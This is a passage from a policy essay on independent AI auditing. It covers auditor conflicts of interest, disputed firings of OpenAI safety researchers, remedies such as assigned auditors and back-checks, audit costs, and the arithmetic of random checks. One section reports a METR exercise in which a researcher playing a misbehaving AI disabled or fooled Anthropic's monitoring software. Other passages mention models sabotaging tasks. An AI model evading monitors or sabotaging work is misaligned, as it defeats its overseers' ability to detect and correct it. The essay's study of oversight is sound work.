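Apollo Research, by contrast, charges a market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* rules out fees that depend on the result and bars Apollo from taking grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must stay out of that developer's evaluation. These rules prevent the most direct conflicts, but an auditor can still hope for another contract, which is what seems to have mattered in Gujarat.

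Other ties are commercial. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer is good evidence that an evaluator values its independence. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also invested in Goodfire in 2025, so a hospital might wonder about Goodfire's motives whether it criticizes OpenAI or praises it.

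Accenture's position at Anthropic resembles Andersen's at Enron more closely. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. The two companies also announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell Claude-based services to businesses, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A harsh report could hurt sales from which Accenture expects to profit. Accenture might not soften its findings, but American law would forbid a financial auditor to have a similar business relationship with a company it audits.

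An evaluator that depends on charitable donors who worry about AI may also have a reason to emphasise dangers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, in October 2026 alone. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, since within eight weeks it largely endorsed one Anthropic report and rejected the argument of another. In any case, a buyer who fears false reassurance should prefer an auditor that leans slightly towards alarm.

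### The October dismissals at OpenAI

An auditor also depends on what employees are willing to tell her. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers and the company disagree about the reason.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

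Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property, and the researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before passing them on. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for a different reason, accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

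OpenAI says that all three researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the breaches went beyond dealings with an outside evaluator. In a statement of 9 October, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It did not specify what the breach was. OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal but makes its account hard to check. METR declined to comment.

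In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers. That belief isn't evidence of what happened. A company can have a sound reason to dismiss an employee who is also a critic, or it can use a real but minor breach as an excuse. Nothing either side had published by mid-October established which happened here.

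Two people who worked with METR lost their jobs at OpenAI, and one says OpenAI gave his contact with METR as the reason. Remaining employees who know this, but can't tell what OpenAI allows them to tell evaluators, may say less in the next audit. OpenAI has a policy that protects employees who raise safety concerns (OpenAI, 2026), but it offers little reassurance if the company can describe a conversation with an evaluator as a leak.

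Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI didn't pull back completely, since METR was among the four organisations it engaged on 16 November. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that under the new arrangements, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages.

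OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time. A list of approved contacts may be a reasonable way to protect secrets, but an employee with bad news might not want the company to know that she is talking to Apollo.

### Which remedies the evidence supports

Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. This would probably help, since the bond ratings and the factory audits both suggest that who pays matters. But developers would still control access. METR already takes no money from them and still needs their permission to enter. If developers also ran the fund, they could together reward lenient auditors, so it would be safer for a public body or a board without company representatives to run it.

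Assigning auditors goes further, because it stops a developer from looking for a lenient one and auditors no longer have to fear losing the client. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. A purely random draw would work badly in AI, where a biosecurity laboratory can't replace a team that studies scheming. An authority could instead draw from a short list of organisations qualified for each type of claim. Some lists would have only two or three names, so the developer could often guess which auditor would be drawn, but it couldn't choose one and would need to give a reason to exclude any.

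Neither remedy gives the auditor access to more information. A law could let an assigned auditor demand records and interview staff in private, and punish a company that retaliated against them. Courts have similar powers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what it called a loss of control in 80 incidents. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to make the company hand over documents, a power no embedded evaluator has. However, lawsuits are slow and mostly concern harm that has already happened.

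Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between auditors and developers. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, found that credit analysts gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them, but not to the other companies they rated. American law makes a company wait a year before hiring a member of its audit team for a top financial post. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

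A long ban on evaluators taking jobs at AI developers would deter some talented researchers from becoming evaluators, because the same few hundred people in AI safety fill both kinds of job and developers often pay much more. Barring evaluators only from joining a developer they have just audited would remove the main temptation and still let them work for others. Disclosure alone would be less burdensome but also less effective, since the hospital can't work out how much to discount a report whose author might want a job at OpenAI.

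Back-checks have the strongest support, although the experiment tested them only together with other changes. They also make the other remedies work better, because an assigned auditor on a fixed fee can still be lazy. In an AI audit, once the first team had finished its report, a second team could pick a random sample of the findings, reopen the underlying records and rerun the tests. The second team could also give auditors a model with a planted fault and see whether they find it.

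Back-checks would be especially useful where the public can't see the evidence, as with METR's heavily redacted study of AI progress at Anthropic. A back-checker could read the unredacted version under the same confidentiality rules and publish only whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions. The hospital would then not have to rely on METR alone. But while repeating an audit exposes careless or slanted work, it doesn't expose a flaw in a method both teams share.

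Somebody has to choose the back-checkers and act on what they find. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this, and it is the model for the body that Brundage and colleagues want for AI. The board found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The board picks riskier audits to inspect, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but it is still uncomfortably high for a profession with a century of practice and agreed standards.

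Inspection seems to improve auditors' work. Some governments used to stop the board from inspecting local auditors of companies listed in the United States. Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared these auditors with foreign auditors the board could inspect. Those open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. The comparison wasn't a randomised experiment, but auditors don't usually report more problems at paying clients without a reason.

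The inspectors need protection from influence too. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of which of its audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect, with help from people who had moved from the board to the firm. They used the lists to clean up those audits before the inspections, and KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty. An AI oversight body would recruit from an even smaller pool, so it would have to keep its inspection plans secret from its inspectors' former colleagues, whether from the body itself or from audit firms. It would also need its own right to enter a developer's offices, because an inspector who saw only the auditor's notes would not learn what the developer had kept from the auditor.

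## What enough auditing costs and whether random checks can replace it

Whether outsiders can examine every model before its release depends on how much auditor time, computing, and secure access to the developer's systems the audits require, and on how long they delay the release.

### Staff and money

AI auditing is still a small field. CNBC (2026) gives figures for METR and for Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry tasks. The British science department published AISI's planned budget (DSIT, 2025). *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports the £120 million ($161 million) added in October 2026.

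| Organisation | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024 | Fewer than 50 full-time |
| Vals AI | A $40 million funding round in August 2026 | About 30, up from eight earlier in the year |
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025–26, then a planned £60 million a year, plus the extra £120 million | More than 100 technical staff |

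If the British government spreads the extra money over the three years from April 2027, AISI's yearly budget will rise to £100 million.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the price of an audit, though none of them is an actual audit price. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a single threat, such as help with biological weapons, could take up to a dozen auditors. Twelve auditors working for 20 business days, which an evaluation often needs according to AEF-1, would spend 240 working days, or about one person-year. AISI's total budget for 2025–26, including computing, is no more than £660,000 per technical employee. At that rate, examining one threat costs just under $900,000. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because AISI also pays for general research and a private firm might pay higher salaries.

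OpenAI's pace in autumn 2026 was about 24 models a year. If each release needs this work for five threats, auditing all of them would take about 120 person-years and cost roughly $100 million each year. Auditing four developers at that pace would require nearly 500 auditors, about ten times METR's staff. These are probably upper estimates, because many releases are smaller versions of another model and would need less work.

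Stein and colleagues also estimated hundreds of staff. They took the number of people American regulators employ in other risky industries and scaled it to an AI industry worth $25 billion in the United States in 2024. They call this a simplistic first estimate, since an industry's size doesn't determine how much auditing it needs. The industry has also grown since then.

Developers could afford the $100 million estimated above. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They calculate that each company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, which they say is similar to what the average S&P 500 company pays its financial auditors. The $100 million is at least twice as much, but it is only 0.1% of $100 billion, the top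 of their range for capital spending.

Finding the people would be harder, because attacking a model's safeguards takes rare specialists who understand both AI and the threat in question. Some of the other work doesn't need them, since compliance auditors can review a company's procedures and software can run standard tests. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies to call on when many models need auditing at once.

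### Computing, access and delay

Computing costs depend heavily on how rare a problem the auditors are looking for. If a model sabotages one task in 1,000, auditors need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing sabotage at least once. At an assumed $100 per long run, that costs $300,000. If the model sabotages one task in 10,000, the same chance of seeing it costs $3 million. Long runs are increasingly necessary because some of the tasks METR now uses would take a person weeks.

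Auditors often get this computing from the companies they audit. Public bodies accept similar help. According to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a British biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits and access, while the government is providing £165 million. This shows that free computing can be worth more than a project's cash budget, though the initiative isn't an audit programme. An auditor that had to buy its own computing would need a much larger budget.

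The developer does most of the work of giving auditors access. Its staff have to answer questions, find records, set up secure computers and check reports for trade secrets. The auditors need good security too, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards would be useful to criminals. Stein and colleagues recommend security clearances for people who examine the inner workings of highly capable models. They also want test questions and results kept out of the data developers use for training, since a model that had seen the questions could pass without being safe.

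Delay may cost more than everything else combined. If a new model would earn $5 million a day more than the one it replaces, a four-week delay (20 business days) costs the developer $140 million. That is about 30 times the estimated cost of examining five threats. A cost of this size would help explain why SecureBio got four days with OpenAI's Astra model.

The developer might not lose all of that money. Some customers would buy later, and fewer would switch to a rival if every rival had to wait too. Auditors could also start before training ended and use the final weeks to check what had changed. METR avoided the problem in its early 2026 study of four companies by assessing their internal models and practices without waiting for a release. METR thinks periodic studies like this are a much more promising way to assess the risk of misaligned models than examining each model when it comes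 out.

### What happens when customers can get a second opinion

Economists have tested whether a second expert keeps the first one honest in markets for repairs and medical treatment. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, ran a laboratory market in which experts diagnosed a problem and sold the treatment. The experts earned more from the expensive treatment, so they were tempted to sell it to people who didn't need it. Letting customers pay for a second opinion significantly reduced this overtreatment. When second opinions became cheaper, customers bought significantly more of them, but overtreatment did not fall further.

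Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report, however, that second opinions made this market significantly more efficient only when they were cheap. When they were expensive, the cost of getting them offset the savings from less overtreatment. In another laboratory experiment they describe, cheaper second opinions also improved efficiency.

Results outside the laboratory are weaker. In the Swiss dental study, the patient who needed no treatment told some of the dentists that he had put his X-ray on a website and was waiting for other dentists' advice. Of those dentists, 27% recommended unnecessary treatment, compared with 29% of those he didn't tell, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *On the value of second opinions*, found that telling computer repair shops about another expert's opinion neither raised the rate of successful repairs nor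 lowered the price. Insurance agents in India gave better advice to customers who had already seen another agent, but only if the first agent's advice had been poor.

These experts may not have expected the second opinion to hurt them, since a dentist could replace a lost patient and faced no fine. An AI auditor would have more to fear if an oversight body repeated her work and published the result.

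A theoretical model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also discuss, suggests a reason to fund such checks in advance. If all experts were diligent, customers would stop paying for second opinions, and experts would then have no reason to be diligent. A government might similarly cut the budget for checking auditors after a few years of finding no problems, even though the auditors had been careful because of the checks.

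Better tests wouldn't necessarily make experts more honest either. *Second opinions and diagnostic uncertainty in expert markets* (Baumann and Rasch, 2024) shows that when experts can misdiagnose minor problems, an increase in fraudulent recommendations of major treatments may offset the gains from more accurate diagnosis.

All of these markets resemble the market for car repairs more than the market for organic tomatoes. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that second opinions have no obvious counterpart for goods like organic food. Another farmer's opinion would not help a buyer judge whether a tomato is organic, though a second laboratory's analysis might. The hospital's problem is mostly the tomato buyer's, so it should value a second auditor more for what she can find than for any effect she has on the first auditor's honesty.

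### What each further auditor is worth

In the earlier example with a shared blind spot, the first auditor catches 180 of the 300 false claims among 1,000. The second catches 45 more and the third about 11 more, each a quarter as many as the auditor before. All three miss the 60 false claims in that blind spot.

To compare this with the price of an audit, suppose a false claim causes $50 million of harm if nobody catches it and none if somebody does. An auditor who examines 1,000 claims and catches 180 false ones prevents an average of $9 million of harm per claim.

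| Auditor | False claims caught | Harm prevented per claim examined |
|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | $9 million |
| Second | 45 | $2.25 million |
| Third | 11 | $560,000 |
| Fourth | 3 | $140,000 |

If examining a claim costs $1 million, it is worth hiring two auditors but not a third. Raising the harm from each false claim 20-fold, to $1 billion, would justify hiring only two more. The 60 false claims in the blind spot would still pass all four auditors, causing an average of $60 million of harm per claim examined.

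### When better access is worth more

If the auditors share the blind spot because the developer withholds certain records from all of them, whoever is paying could spend the next million dollars on getting those records instead of hiring another auditor.

After one audit, a second auditor would catch 45 more false claims. To match that at the same price, better access would have to expose 45 of the 60 claims in the blind spot, or 75%. After two audits, a third auditor would catch only 11 more, so better access would have to expose 19% of the blind spot. If access cost twice as much as an auditor, exposing 38% would be enough. With these numbers, it usually makes sense to hire a second auditor first and pay for better access next.

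The order can change if the blind spot is larger. If it accounted for three-quarters of the first auditor's misses instead of half, it would contain 90 false claims, and a second auditor would catch only about 26 outside it. Buying better access first would then make sense if it exposed just 29% of the blind spot. Nobody knows the real proportion for AI audits, but planting faults and seeing which auditors miss them would give an estimate.

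METR's work at Anthropic in early 2026 shows what auditors can learn from inside access. One of its researchers spent weeks there playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR also found that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they could have read his notes and brainstorming. It concluded that current models would find the same attack very hard because a monitor can read their reasoning. Auditors who had used only Anthropic's public products, however many there were, could not have discovered the monitors' weakness or how much access to the attacker's reasoning would have helped.

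METR says the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It wrote this in a progress report for its donors, so it had a reason to emphasise the benefits. But the monitoring test supports this claim, because the test produced a specific finding that Anthropic could act on.

### Checking some models at random

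Tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, and many people report honestly because they might be chosen. Could AI auditors do the same? Let *f* be the share of models they check, *h* the probability that a check exposes a false claim, *F* the penalty for a developer that gets caught, and *g* what it gains from the false claim. Lying doesn't pay if

*f* × *h* × *F* > *g*.

The penalty can be a fine, a lost licence or lost customers. If the developer gains 1 by lying, a check exposes 60% of false claims and the penalty is 10, the developer breaks even when auditors check one model in six, and checking slightly more than that deters lying. If the penalty is 1.5, the expected penalty is only 0.9 even when auditors check every model, so the developer still gains by lying.

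| Chance that a check exposes a false claim | Penalty, as a multiple of the gain | Share of models to check |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | More than one in six |
| 60% | 5 | More than one in three |
| 60% | 1.5 | Checking all of them is not enough |
| 20% | 10 | More than half |
| 10% | 10 | Checking all of them only breaks even |

Penalties this large exist in other fields. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that China fines companies five to ten times what they earn from an unlicensed export. At the same rate, an AI developer that gained $100 million by using a false claim to release a model early would be fined up to $1 billion.

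The probability of detection is a bigger obstacle. In Das and colleagues' theoretical model, an audit always exposes a false report. That is a reasonable simplification for a benefits agency checking whether an applicant has understated his savings. It might also be roughly right for a developer's claim that it ran a certain test, if the auditor can see the original records. But evaluators told NPR that their tests reveal little about an AI model's behaviour in other settings, so for claims about behaviour the chance of detection may be closer to 10% than to 60%. Random checks are therefore much better suited to claims about what the company did than to claims about how its model behaves.

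Random checks can be more likely for some models than for others. Under Das and colleagues' solution, auditors more often check people who would gain more by lying, if the penalty is the same. A false claim about a flagship model might bring a developer a gain of 3, and one about a minor update a gain of 0.5. If the penalty is 10 and a check catches 60% of false claims, auditors would have to check more than half of the flagship models but only a little over one in twelve of the updates to make lying unprofitable.

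The agency can also announce these rates in advance. Das and colleagues find that it gains nothing by waiting to see everyone's reports before setting them. However, they assume so many applicants that no single one affects the overall pattern, which isn't true of a handful of AI developers. Even if the rates are public, the agency must keep secret which models it will audit until the developer has made its claims. Otherwise, the developer will be careful only with the models it knows auditors will check.

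### Mistakes and catastrophes

Random checks deter a developer from making claims it knows to be false, but they do much less about false claims it believes. Suppose a developer releases 30 models, and six have a serious flaw its staff haven't noticed. Auditors who detect 60% of such flaws will find three or four on average if they check every model, but fewer than one if they check five at random. A large penalty doesn't change these numbers, because the developer doesn't know it has anything to fix.

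A possible penalty gives the developer a reason to test more carefully. But if the penalty is as large for an honest mistake as for a lie, staff may avoid looking for problems or writing down their doubts. A smaller penalty for problems the developer finds and reports itself would reduce that risk.

Checks before release can also make a model safer, apart from any deterrence. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that evaluations can be part of a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a developer decides whether to release a model. A model that auditors skip doesn't get this outside help.

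For minor harms, random checks may still save enough money to justify missing some flaws. If each audit costs $1 million, auditing five of 30 models instead of all of them saves $25 million. If an unnoticed flaw would cause $10 million of harm, an audit that detects 60% of flaws is worth its cost only if the chance of such a flaw is above 17%.

For a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the same check is worth its price if the model has more than a one in 600,000 chance of causing it. If each of the 25 unchecked models had a one in 100,000 chance, skipping the checks would add $150 million of expected harm to save $25 million. In most cases, nothing would happen and skipping them would look sensible, but a single catastrophe would cost 40,000 times the amount saved.

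So an authority could draw models at random to check whether the developer had kept its records honestly, and still have auditors test whether each important release could help someone build biological weapons or poses other catastrophic risks. Testing every important release makes sense only if the tests have a real chance of finding the danger. If they would almost certainly miss it, the million dollars would be better spent improving the tests.

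### Who can't afford an audit

The cost of an audit depends mostly on what a model can do, and much less on its developer's revenue. Examining five threats at $900,000 each costs $4.5 million, which is 0.045% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 45% for one that earns $10 million. If every developer had to pay for its own audits, the expense would barely affect large companies, but some start-ups would give up or sell themselves to a larger rival. A university group that gives its model away would have no sales to cover the cost. The hospital would then have fewer developers to choose from.

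Exempting small companies, as some laws do by setting revenue thresholds, would solve this problem, but a company with few customers can still build a dangerous model. Basing the exemption on the model would be safer. An inexpensive set of automated tests could show whether a model was close to having a dangerous capability, and only models that were would need the full examination. Most small developers' models would probably need only the automated tests. The United States already handles radio equipment in a similar way. Stein and colleagues explain that private parties do most of the work because there are too many devices for the regulator to test and the potential harm is fairly low.

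A common fund could pay for audits of the few small developers whose models do need a full audit. Under Koivula and Tlaie's formula, a start-up that spent $20 million on general-purpose AI would contribute $10,000, and its larger competitors would cover most of the bill. They might object to paying for a rival's audit, but they would also suffer if a rival's model caused a disaster that turned the public against the industry.

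Random checks would lower the average cost for small companies, but any company chosen would still face the full bill unless a fund paid it. Deterrence is also weakest for these companies, because nobody can collect a penalty larger than a company's assets. If a start-up could gain $10 million from a false claim and had only $15 million to lose, its penalty would be at most 1.5 times the gain, and even checking all its models wouldn't deter it. Requiring it to carry insurance or leave a deposit before each release would put more money at stake, but large companies could bear this extra cost much more easily.
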